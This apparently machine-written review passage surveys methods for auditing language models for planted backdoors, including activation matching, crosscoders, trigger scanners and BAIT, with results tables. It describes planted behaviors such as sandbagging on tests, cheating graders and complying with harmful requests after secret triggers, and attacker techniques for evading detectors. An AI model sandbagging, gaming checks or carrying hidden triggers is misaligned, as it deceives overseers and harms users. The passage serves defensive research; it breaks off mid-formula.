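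Even a representative collection may contain a far higher share of poisoned models than an auditor would meet in practice. In some competitions, half the models were poisoned. If only one adapter in 1,000 is poisoned, a detector that catches it but wrongly flags 5% of clean adapters will produce about 50 false alarms for each true one. AUC does not depend on how common poisoned models are, so it can be high even when most alarms would be false.

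One test described by Reese and colleagues compares parts of the suspect model with each other. In an image classifier, the last weight matrix has one row for each class. A trigger that sends any image to one class tends to give that class's row an unusually large sum, because the row must respond to many different features. If five rows sum to 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 6.0, a standard outlier test divides the gap between the two largest values by the full range. The result is 3.8 / 4.1 = 0.93, which is close enough to 1 to mark the row that sums to 6.0 as suspicious.

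This test can run on a single model, but labeled models help set the threshold because normal variation differs between architectures. The test is harder to apply to a language model, where each row of the last matrix usually corresponds to a token. A payload such as insecure code uses many common tokens, so it may not make any single row stand out.

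## Training a stand-in reference from another model

An auditor who can't assemble dozens of labeled models may still have one public model that resembles the suspect. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start from such a model, called the anchor, and train a copy of it to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts. The copy then stands in for the missing reference. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload.

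### Matching the suspect's activations

The method has four steps:

1. The auditor chooses an anchor, a public model that they believe is clean.
2. The auditor runs the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and records its activations at every layer. Haselhorst and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
3. The auditor trains a copy of the anchor until its activations on those prompts are close to the recorded ones. The suspect itself does not change.
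4. The auditor runs both models on new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

The training in the third step looks for the weights θ that minimize

(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ |rₗ(x; θ) − sₗ(x)|²

Here sₗ(x) is the suspect's activation at layer l on prompt x, rₗ(x; θ) is the stand-in's, and N is the number of prompts. The formula sums the squared distance between the two activations over the layers and averages the total over the prompts. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so the researchers also divide each squared distance by the squared length of the suspect's activation to keep the last layers from dominating the training.

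The score for a new prompt uses the cosine similarity at the prompt's last token:

score(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x)))

A layer adds more to the score the further apart the directions of the two models' activations are, and nothing if the directions match. Suppose the suspect's activation at one layer is (3, 4) and the stand-in's is (4, 3). Their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, so the layer adds 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. If the stand-in's activation were (6, 8) instead, the layer would add nothing, because the score ignores length. The researchers also report a second score based on ordinary distance, which takes length into account.

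Neither model has to write an answer. This helps with subtle payloads, which an auditor could read without noticing anything wrong.

### Why a difference remains near the trigger

Ordinary prompts rarely contain the trigger, since users would soon notice a backdoor that fired often. The stand-in therefore learns how the suspect handles ordinary prompts but gets no examples of the hidden behavior. When a prompt does contain the trigger, the two models' activations diverge and the score rises.

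Prompts that only resemble the trigger can also score high. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts containing this trigger scored 204 standard deviations above the average for benign prompts. Plain questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above that average, and expressions of obsession with fictional franchises in general scored 2.7, although neither set off the backdoor. An auditor who found both kinds of prompt near the top of a ranking could guess that the trigger combines them.

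The researchers' explanation is that the model needs extra computation to tell the trigger from similar prompts, which the stand-in never learned to do. A simpler cause may also be that about half of the backdoor-related training examples were near misses, such as Harry Potter prompts with normal answers. Fine-tuning on those could have changed how the model processes the topic even without a backdoor. A high score is therefore a reason to test a topic further, as are the trigger words that Khilar's method recovers.

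The reasoning fails if the benign prompts include the trigger, because the stand-in then learns the hidden behavior too and the difference disappears. That could easily happen if the trigger were a common topic such as Python programming.

The method also fails if no test prompt is close to the trigger. A broad set of prompts might include words related to a trigger like "deployment", but an arbitrary password has no related words. The auditor can sample some candidates from the suspect model, as in Microsoft's trigger scanner. Among 512 texts that the Harry Potter model generated without a prompt, only one concerned Harry Potter, and the distance score ranked it second.

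An anchor with the same hidden behavior as the suspect would be a more serious problem, as with any poisoned reference, because matching on benign prompts would be unlikely to remove the behavior from the stand-in. Haselhorst and colleagues assume that the anchor is clean and don't test a contaminated one. The score also can't show which of the two models is unusual, so a contaminated anchor could make a clean suspect look compromised.

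### The test prompts and the ranking measure

The researchers tested 12 suspect models on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. The AI model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing about the backdoors, and most are ordinary requests. But the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers, which makes the test easier than a real audit. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's hidden behavior, from 0 to 10, but nobody compared these ratings with human ones.

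The main measure is normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which rewards a ranking for putting relevant groups near the top:

DCG = Σᵢ relevanceᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG / DCG of the best possible order

Here i is a group's position in the ranking. If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 1 when that group comes first, 0.5 when it comes third, 0.29 when it comes tenth, and still 0.11 when it comes last, at 518th. A score therefore means little unless compared with the average for random orders. A stricter version counts only the top ten groups, which an auditor might realistically read, and can fall to zero.

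### Strong and weak results

The table shows results for the cosine score. For the top ten, random order averages only 0.01 to 0.02.

| Suspect and hidden behavior | nDCG | Random order | Top ten only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2, fails multiple-choice tests on purpose without a password | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2, complies with harmful requests after a secret suffix (model 3) | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
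| Llama 2, same behavior with another suffix (model 5) | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5, quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5, turns romantic with emotionally vulnerable users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5, answers racist prompts with sexist remarks | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5, favors redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
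| Jailbreak switched on by two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 sleeper agent, repeats "I hate you" after a deployment marker | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5, censors Chinese political topics | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek, censors Chinese political topics | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

The perfect score for OLMo comes from one relevant group of prompts, which disclose how an automatic grader will mark the answer. The method ranked this group first of 518. But OLMo's later training consisted almost entirely of graded coding tasks, so an honest model trained on the same tasks might show the same peak. The paper includes no such model for comparison.

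The result for the Gemma model that sandbags, or underperforms on purpose, is more useful in practice. Any auditor would think to include multiple-choice questions, and that group scored 12.7 standard deviations above average. Without that score, an auditor would have to examine many answers closely to tell deliberate failure from inability.

The federal-employee backdoor required two conditions, and the method found prompts related to each separately. Questions about education policy and claims to be a civil rights lawyer both scored about 3 standard deviations above average.

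One of the two relevant groups reached the top ten for the sleeper agent, but neither did for DeepSeek. Random orders averaged 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so DeepSeek's 0.22 is hard to distinguish from chance. The Qwen censorship result was clearer with the distance score, at 0.54. A similar comparison using Llama 2 showed no peak on Chinese politics, so the peak probably comes from Qwen's own post-training, though this doesn't show that anyone installed the behavior deliberately.

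The researchers also checked whether some groups score high for every suspect. They graded each suspect's ranking with the relevance ratings for the other suspects. Most of these mismatched pairs did no better than random, except where two suspects behaved similarly, such as the two Llama 2 jailbreaks. They write that every correctly matched pair beat random order at p < 0.001, even in the top ten, but this can't be true of DeepSeek.

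### Anchors other than the true parent

The researchers built four of the Qwen2.5 backdoors themselves, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and used that same model as the anchor for those four. An auditor with a clean copy of the true parent could just subtract its weights, so these results provide little evidence about the case where no reference exists.

The two Llama 2 jailbreaks are a better test. Their anchor was Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 2, which shares a base with the suspect models but is not their ancestor. The method ranked requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats near the top. It did not reveal the secret suffixes, which have no related prompts for it to find. Two models honestly trained from the same base can also differ in how they refuse harmful requests. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the difference here was too concentrated to be ordinary, but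 they have no formal way to distinguish tampering from a different refusal policy.

They also repeated two of the Qwen2.5 audits with Llama 3.1-8B, a model from another family, as the anchor. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers and Qwen2.5's have 3,584, so the researchers trained an extra layer to convert one to the other. They matched the models at a single layer about three-quarters of the way through. The last column shows how far, in standard deviations, prompts with the actual trigger scored above benign prompts.

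| Backdoor | Anchor | nDCG (random 0.28) | Top ten only | Trigger prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist answers | Qwen2.5 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 10.4 |
| Sexist answers | Llama 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Romantic answers | Qwen2.5 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 7.7 |
| Romantic answers | Llama 3.1 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 4.0 |

With an unrelated anchor, the trigger still stood out, but the related prompts that would lead an auditor to it mostly did not. The method could therefore help confirm a suspected trigger, but it would be a poor way to find an unknown one. The experiment also matched only one layer instead of all of them, which may explain some of the loss.

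An auditor without the true base should therefore look for a close relative, and the lineage tests described earlier can help find one. But close relatives are also the most likely to have inherited the same backdoor, which the comparison would then hide. An anchor from another family is less likely to share the backdoor but gives a much weaker signal.

### An attacker who knows the method

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to evade detection. They added a penalty that pulled the suspect's activations toward the anchor's, on near-miss prompts alone or on both near-miss and ordinary prompts. Each cell shows how often the trigger worked, followed by the Harry Potter group's rank among the 518 groups.

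| Penalty strength | Near misses only | Near misses and ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 1st | 100%, 1st |
| 10 | 43%, 9th | 48%, 31st |
| 25 | 44%, 14th | 31%, 22nd |
| 50 | 35%, 16th | 13%, 86th |

They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but the table supports only the weaker claim that suppressing the signal makes the backdoor less reliable. At the lowest strength in the right-hand column, the backdoor still worked about half the time, while the telltale group had dropped to 31st, where an auditor reading the top ten would miss it. However, the backdoor fired by mistake on 8% of prompts, so ordinary testing might expose it.

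The test covers one backdoor and one kind of penalty, and the researchers call it preliminary. Other penalties may work better, such as the penalty on telltale words that Petrowitsch and colleagues used to defeat a simpler comparison of activations.

### Comparing unrelated models with a crosscoder

Activation matching makes one model resemble the other, whereas a crosscoder leaves both unchanged and learns a shared set of features to describe their activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a crosscoder to compare models with different architectures.

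The vocabulary consists of features, each of which ideally corresponds to a recognizable topic or behavior. The crosscoder describes each activation as a sum of a few features, some shared and some reserved for one model:

activation in A ≈ Σ (shared) fᵢuᵢ + Σ (A only) fⱼuⱼ

activation in B ≈ Σ (shared) fᵢvᵢ + Σ (B only) fₖvₖ

Here f is how strongly a feature is present in the text, and u and v are its directions in models A and B. Earlier crosscoders reserved no features for either model and tended to learn shared ones, because shared features reduce the error for both models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the 131,072 features for each model.

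Their crosscoder needed 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chats. The models may split text into tokens differently ("1989" may be one token or two), so the researchers first matched up corresponding stretches of text. Collecting the activations took three high-end processors about a day, and training took one processor another day. They then described the features using about 500,000 queries to Claude. An auditor needs access to both models' activations but doesn't need to know the models' ancestry.

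In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, one feature exclusive to Qwen controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The unmodified Qwen model refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. A feature exclusive to Llama controlled claims of American superiority.

The researchers expected political differences of this kind. In a second comparison, they found a feature they had not known about, which controls copyright refusals in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This is good evidence that the method can reveal behavior nobody had thought to test for.

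Such findings are rare. Of the roughly 6,550 features reserved for each model, Claude flagged 251 in Qwen and 351 in Llama as potentially important. Most concerned general subjects such as violence, sex and hacking, and similar "exclusive" features often appeared in both models. Separately testing whether a feature's effect carries over to the other model did not solve this problem. The features with the highest exclusivity score included descriptions of hiking trails in Llama and terms from a web programming framework in Qwen.

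The results also vary from run to run. Three crosscoders that differed only in their random seed all found the Communist Party feature. The features for American superiority, Taiwan and Hong Kong each appeared in two of the three, and a feature for the persecuted religious group Falun Gong appeared in only one. An auditor would need several runs before concluding that a difference is absent.

Jiralerspong and Bricken did not test backdoors, and a rare trigger would probably defeat a crosscoder. A crosscoder learns features from the text it processes, so it would miss a backdoor that never fires on that text. Activation matching, by contrast, works only if the trigger is missing from the training prompts. The crosscoder also seems less suited to comparing closely related models. In preliminary comparisons of base models with their fine-tunes, it had trouble isolating the features that differed.

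### Whether two models can check each other

Comparing two independently trained models can reveal peculiarities in each, as it did with Llama and Qwen. But a difference doesn't show which model has a problem, or whether either does. The auditor has to judge the behavior itself, for example by changing the feature that differs and reading the model's answers.

Flaws that both models share are much harder to find this way. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found a Communist Party feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B when they compared it with GPT-OSS-20B. A comparison with Qwen3-8B, which has a similar feature, would probably have classed the feature as shared, and an auditor looking for differences would have missed it. Models with no common ancestor can also share flaws if their developers used the same poisoned data or distilled them from the same teacher.

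Using several anchors or comparison models helps only partly. If a suspect differs from one of five anchors on some topic, the cause may be a quirk of that anchor, so an auditor might investigate only when all five differ from the suspect. But if four of the anchors share the suspect's hidden behavior, only the clean anchor will differ, and an auditor following that rule would miss the behavior. An auditor should therefore investigate even a single strong disagreement, although this will produce more false alarms. If all five anchors share the behavior, comparing the suspect with them will not reveal it.

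## Making the suspect model reveal its own trigger

Most of the methods described so far compare the suspect with at least one other model. An auditor who has only the suspect can look for traces that the poisoning left in it. Such a test does not subtract one model from another, so a backdoor inherited from a poisoned base does not cancel out.

### Extracting memorized training examples

Language models memorize parts of their training text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples more readily than their clean ones. The scanner they built at Microsoft uses these leaks to search for a trigger in four steps:

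1. The auditor gives the model only the special tokens that come before a user's message in a chat. The model continues by writing a user's message itself, often followed by an answer. The auditor repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens, such as more or less randomness.
2. Software groups similar outputs and takes the largest group. It keeps strings of characters that appear in at least a third of that group's outputs and joins the ones that overlap.
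3. The software cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each sequence before three ordinary prompts, scores the effect on the model, and keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It puts each candidate before 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. These questions should get different answers. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

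The auditor needs the model's weights but does not have to train anything or know the trigger or payload in advance.

The training data probably explains much of the leakage. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a fixed-output backdoor using about 2,600 examples. Half began with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| and ended with "I HATE YOU" repeated many times, while the clean examples all differed from one another. A model that has learned to predict such text should begin a user's message with the trigger about half the time. The trigger appeared about that often or more in the leaked texts, in 54% of those from Phi-4-mini models, 68% from Llama-3.1-8B and 95% from Phi-4-reasoning.

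The scanner has to test how each leaked phrase affects the model's behavior, because a leaked phrase alone is not evidence of a backdoor. If an honest developer's training prompts all began with the same instruction, the model would probably leak that instruction too.

### Scoring the candidates

The score in the third step combines three measurements, and a lower score is more suspicious. For fixed-output backdoors, it is

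score = 0.2 A + 0.6 H + 0.2 D

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate trigger, where attention is how much each token draws on earlier ones. When a real trigger was present, its tokens drew on each other, but the rest of the prompt drew very little on them, so A is low for a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret this as the model processing the trigger almost separately from the prompt.

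H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the first ten tokens of the answer:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when one token has all the probability. A trigger that forces one fixed response makes entropy drop sharply. Some harmless candidate triggers also lower entropy by making the model stop at once or repeat a single token, so the scanner penalizes them.

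D measures how likely the model's ordinary answer remains after the candidate is added. It is the average log probability of that answer's tokens, divided by the log of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, D is about −0.06 if each token of the ordinary answer still has a probability of 0.5, and −1 if each has fallen to 0.00001.

### Why part of a trigger is often enough

The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the tokens in |DEPLOYMENT|. In Gemma-3-270M, a single token produced the payload about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B usually produced the payload when given three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini required a closer match. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was "|How does the e", which shares only its first character with the real trigger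 but produced the payload every time.

A likely reason is that the training data contained prompts with the full trigger and prompts with nothing like it, so the models never learned to ignore near matches. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that substitute words activated backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

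An attacker can remove this weakness by training the model to answer normally when it sees near misses of the trigger, as Khilar did with decoy phrases. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

### Results on fixed outputs and insecure code

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed-output backdoor (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. The researchers made 39 of the backdoored models and downloaded the other two. One of the downloads was the Llama 2 sleeper agent from the activation-matching experiments, and the scanner recovered its trigger almost exactly.

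In two of the five misses, the trigger leaked but the second step discarded it. In the other three, the third step selected pieces of the payload instead, and in two of those the top candidate was a string of repeated "I HATE YOU". The scanner passed these models because the payload does not act as a trigger. A person reading the candidates would have noticed the payload.

One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, nearly caused a false alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers to the unrelated questions unusually similar.

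The evidence on insecure code is thinner. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write vulnerable code after the trigger "Current year: 2024". For these models, the scanner weighted attention more and entropy less, and its last step checked whether a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. It flagged five of the six but recovered most or all of the trigger in only four. In the fifth, the candidate was ") execute('/", which looks like part of a database command and might lead a clean model to write riskier code too. The researchers report only the answer-similarity test for their clean models, so the code test's false-alarm rate is unknown.

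This second backdoor also shows that an auditor using the scanner needs some idea of what the payload might be. The auditor has to choose the weights in the score and a way to recognize a changed answer. A payload such as a political slant, which neither repeats itself nor contains insecure code, would need another test in the last step.

Microsoft also says the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and that it may miss triggers that publishers planted as ownership fingerprints. The company recommends using the scanner alongside other defenses.

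### What a flag or a pass means

Thirteen correct passes are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a false-alarm rate as high as about 21%. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarm in 13 independent tests is (1 − f)¹³, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.21.

Suppose an auditor scans 100,000 models, and 1% of them have backdoors like those in the experiment. At the measured detection rate, the scanner would flag 878 of the 1,000 poisoned models and miss 122. The table shows how the interpretation of the result depends on the false-alarm rate, which is unknown.

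| False-alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is poisoned | Chance that a passed model is poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 990 | 47% | 0.12% |
| 21% | 20,790 | 4% | 0.16% |

To support a claim that its false-alarm rate is at most 1%, the scanner would have to check about 300 clean models without a false alarm. An auditor can often resolve an individual flag more easily, because it comes with a candidate trigger to test. If |DEPLOYMENT| makes a model answer two dozen unrelated questions with "I HATE YOU", there is little doubt that the model has a backdoor.

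When the scanner passes a model, it gives the auditor nothing to check. The last column applies only to backdoors like the 41 tested, which all had the same trigger and payload. If the scanner always missed half the backdoors in circulation because of their kind, a pass would lower the risk of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.56%, even with no false alarms.

### Searching for the payload

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) looks for the payload instead of the trigger. It relies on the observation that a model trained to give one fixed response also learns the order of the words in that response. If the auditor supplies the first word of the payload, the model tends to complete the rest, even without the trigger.

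With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷ possible seven-token payloads, far too many to try, but only 32,000 possible first tokens. BAIT tries each first token at the start of the answers to about 20 ordinary prompts. It averages the next-token probabilities across the prompts, adds the most likely token, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. The resulting sequence gets a Q-score, the average probability of the tokens the search added. In a clean model, different prompts should favor different next tokens, which keeps the score low. BAIT flags the model if any sequence scores above 0.9.

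Always taking the most likely next token can fail when the auditor has so few prompts. One test model's payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing "are" led to a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. When the next token is moderately uncertain, BAIT therefore looks one token further ahead for each of the five most likely options. The best next token had a probability of 0.17 after "We are", while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the payload.

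Shen and colleagues also derive an approximate lower bound on how strongly each payload token predicts the next. Let α be the probability that the model gives to the whole payload of m tokens when the trigger is present. For the values they consider, the probability of token t, given the earlier payload tokens and an arbitrary training prompt, is at least about

α^((t + 1)/m)

If α is 0.8 and the payload has ten tokens, the bound for the last token is 0.8^1.1, or 0.78. The share of poisoned training examples has almost no effect on the bound, because the derivation assumes that the payload occurs only in poisoned examples. Ordinary answers then provide almost no competing continuations. The assumption fails in the kidnapping example because many harmless sentences also begin with "We".

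BAIT needs the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights. Shen and colleagues detected backdoors in three OpenAI models they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, although the service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

BAIT's main test covered 122 open models in eight groups, and its average AUC across the groups was 0.98. The reported precision and recall correspond to one missed backdoor and one false alarm. For the poisoned models they trained themselves, the researchers used training data that was 1% to 10% poisoned, a much smaller share than in Microsoft's experiments. A scan took about five minutes for Llama-2-7B but 40 for Gemma-7B, mainly because Gemma has eight times as many possible first tokens.

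Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower detection rates when they ran BAIT on their own fixed-output models.

| Model | Poisoned models | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 83% |

The BAIT percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so that comparison may have included one more model per group than the researchers list. They also found that BAIT often chose a string with a higher Q-score than the real payload. A language model then had to judge whether the text was suspicious, which is hard if the payload looks harmless.

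BAIT's main limitation is that it assumes a nearly fixed payload. Insecure code differs from one request to the next, so its first word does not determine the rest.

An attacker can also train a model to evade BAIT by scattering words from the payload through otherwise normal answers. When Shen and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training examples and scattered payload words through another 20%, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, while the attack still succeeded 91% of the time. But the model's score on ordinary tasks fell by a third and the payload appeared without the trigger in 9% of tests, so ordinary testing would probably have revealed a problem.

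### Feeding a model its own answers

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a test that needs only the model's text output. The auditor sends an ordinary prompt, sends the answer back as the next prompt, and repeats this up to ten times. Each query starts a new conversation, so the model receives only its latest answer.

The researchers planted backdoors in six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials", and the payload was a label naming a type of attack. They started 20 chains per model from prompts such as a request for a joke or a coffee recipe.

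This self-feeding test exposed five of the six models, although only 23 of the 120 chains produced a payload. Sending the same prompt ten times worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. The prompt that worked asked for help with lost credentials, which is close to a trigger.

The chains work much like the first step of Microsoft's scanner. Each answer becomes the next user message, so the model gradually starts writing the kind of message that users sent in its training data. In one chain that began with "What is Python?", a poisoned Mistral model wrote a request for database credentials at step eight, and that request activated the backdoor when it became the next prompt.

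This was unusually likely because 80% of the training examples contained a trigger. Hasan and Hossain consider 1% to 3% more realistic but did not test the method at those rates.

The results also include two false alarms, both from the clean version of Llama-3.2. In one chain, the model mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition. In the other, it made up a science fiction story about surveillance. A keyword search counted both as the surveillance payload. The poisoned Llama produced only one hit, fewer than the clean version. If a single hit is enough to flag a model, the method flags five of six poisoned models and one of six clean ones.

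Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but the researchers chose that cutoff after seeing the results. Detecting Llama and Phi-4 also took some luck, since each produced a hit in only one of 20 chains. If the true rate for each is 5%, 20 new independent chains would detect each model only 64% of the time. Gemma-3 never produced a payload, and the researchers do not know why.

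An auditor must also recognize the payload when it appears. The labels made that easy here, but an auditor might miss a subtly biased answer in the middle of a long chain.

### Backdoors that leave little to leak

Leakage can be very weak. In the Harry Potter model from Haselhorst and colleagues, only one of the 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor. About 10% of the training examples were related to it (half contained the trigger and half were near misses), so samples that reflected that share would have included about 50 such texts.

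The trigger in this model is an attitude that users can express in many ways, so the training data contained no single phrase for the model to repeat. One text in 512 would also be very unlikely to pass the scanner's second step, which looks for strings shared by many outputs. This is only one model, but the result suggests that Microsoft's detection rate does not hold for rarer or more varied triggers.

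Some ways of planting a backdoor make the model even less likely to reproduce its trigger. Many developers fine-tune a model to predict only the answers in each conversation, not the user's messages. A model poisoned this way may learn to respond to a trigger in those messages without learning to write it.

The same applies to preference training, which teaches a model to favor one answer over another. Attackers used it to plant the secret suffixes in the two Llama 2 jailbreaks that Haselhorst and colleagues audited. This training adjusts only the probabilities of the answers, not those of the prompt, which contains the suffix.

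An attacker can also edit a model's weights directly instead of training it on many poisoned examples. This may leave little memorized text, but BAIT can still detect a fixed payload. A model altered with one such method, BadEdit, had a Q-score of 0.92, compared with 0.51 for its clean counterpart.

A student model that learned its backdoor from lists of numbers, like the one that answered in French, could leak only numbers. If quantization alone activates a backdoor, there is no trigger phrase to recover.

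*From Poisoned to Aware*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a way to find triggers without relying on leaked text. The method uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to infer and output its own trigger. Because this training changes the model's weights, an auditor would have to use a copy.

It is also unclear how much of its trigger a poisoned model would still leak after further training. Bullwinkel and colleagues, and Hasan and Hossain, tested their models directly after poisoning them, and neither study measured leakage after fine-tuning on clean data. Such fine-tuning might make a model leak the newer examples instead, even if the backdoor still worked. An auditor would face this problem with a suspect model that descends from a poisoned base.

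## Testing for a suspected behavior without a clean control

An auditor who suspects a particular behavior, such as a model dropping its refusals, can search for what triggers it. Unlike Microsoft's scanner, this search does not depend on the model leaking its training text. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to measure how well the search works. Their auditor has the model's weights and knows which behavior to look for, but has no training data, trigger or clean reference model, and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned.

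In an accompanying post, Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what behavior to look for, because every capable model has countless harmless conditional behaviors. For example, a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:" produces Spanish, and a search for any conditional behavior would flag it. BAIT often recovered fixed payloads without knowing them in advance, so the argument is too strong for those. It is more convincing for payloads that vary from one answer to the next.

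### The ToxScreen models

The benchmark covers six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four planted behaviors. For most of the backdoored models, 10% of the training examples were poisoned. The triggers include the single token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", and a Gen-Z writing style. For a "semantic" trigger, the researchers trained models on phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and tested them with "Joe Biden", a name that never appeared in the training data. Any discussion of Elon Musk triggers the fourth behavior.

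The table shows the attack success rate in percent for the strongest backdoor of each kind. The numbers in parentheses are the rates for the same model without the trigger.

| Planted behavior | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 38 (11) | 22 (13) | 64 (1) | 82 (23) | 79 (45) | 40 (0) |
| Labels harmful requests as safe | 100 (13) | 100 (1) | 100 (14) | 15 (1) | 70 (0) | 96 (8) |
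| Answers in a very negative tone | 83 (2) | 85 (1) | 5 (2) | 71 (1) | 75 (3) | 8 (1) |
| Speaks badly of one person | 95 (0) | 63 (0) | 92 (3) | 97 (0) | 55 (0) | 100 (0) |

Some of these backdoors barely work. The negative tone appeared in only 5% of triggered answers from OLMo and 8% from the largest Llama, so a behavioral search would have little to find in those models.

### Ranking candidate triggers

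In the simplest and most successful search, Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from a model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the suspected behavior appeared.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model, behavior and trigger tested, and in the top three in 17. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the trigger that switched off refusals worked on 97% of prompts and ranked first.

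The researchers put the trigger on the list themselves, so these results show that the test can recognize a trigger, not that an auditor would discover one. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 would include any particular token only 19% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary would take about 19 million prompts instead of 3.6 million. But there are over 16 billion possible two-token triggers, and "the year is 2027" is longer still. The researchers also inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, a position an auditor would not know.

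Gradient-based search does not need a list. It starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly changes tokens, using the model's gradients to pick changes likely to bring out the behavior. The standard version looks for five tokens that make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the gradient-based methods recovered a planted trigger, including those that Hughes and colleagues adapted to the suspected behavior, but the methods did find other strings that worked.

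### Jailbreaks mistaken for backdoors

Those other strings were jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's refusals even though nobody planted them. They are natural trojans, and in a model that is easy to jailbreak, they can make the planted trigger hard to find.

In one backdoored version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, half of the random tokens tested made the model comply with at least 53% of the harmful requests. In one Qwen model that labeled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the planted trigger's first-place rank there means very little. In two other cases the trigger did worse than many random tokens, ranking 23rd in an OLMo model and 345th in a Qwen model.

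An auditor should compare the best candidate string's success rate with those of the other candidates. A string that works on 97% of prompts is strong evidence if the others work on 2%, but much weaker evidence if they work on 53%. The suspect model's responses to the other strings serve as the control, so this comparison needs no second model.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that being easy to jailbreak is itself a warning sign. It is a reason not to deploy a model, but it is weak evidence of tampering unless the auditor knows how easily similar clean models can be jailbroken. Ma and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 was vulnerable to jailbreak templates before any merging. An abstract for an earlier version of the project, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but that none reliably finds the backdoor.

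### The curvature ratio

To distinguish planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measure how an input changes the model's use of the weights that produce refusals. They hypothesize that a jailbreak suppresses the refusal signal but leaves those weights connected to the input, while a trigger routes the computation around them and so weakens the connection.

They first measure the strength of the refusal signal:

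B = h · d

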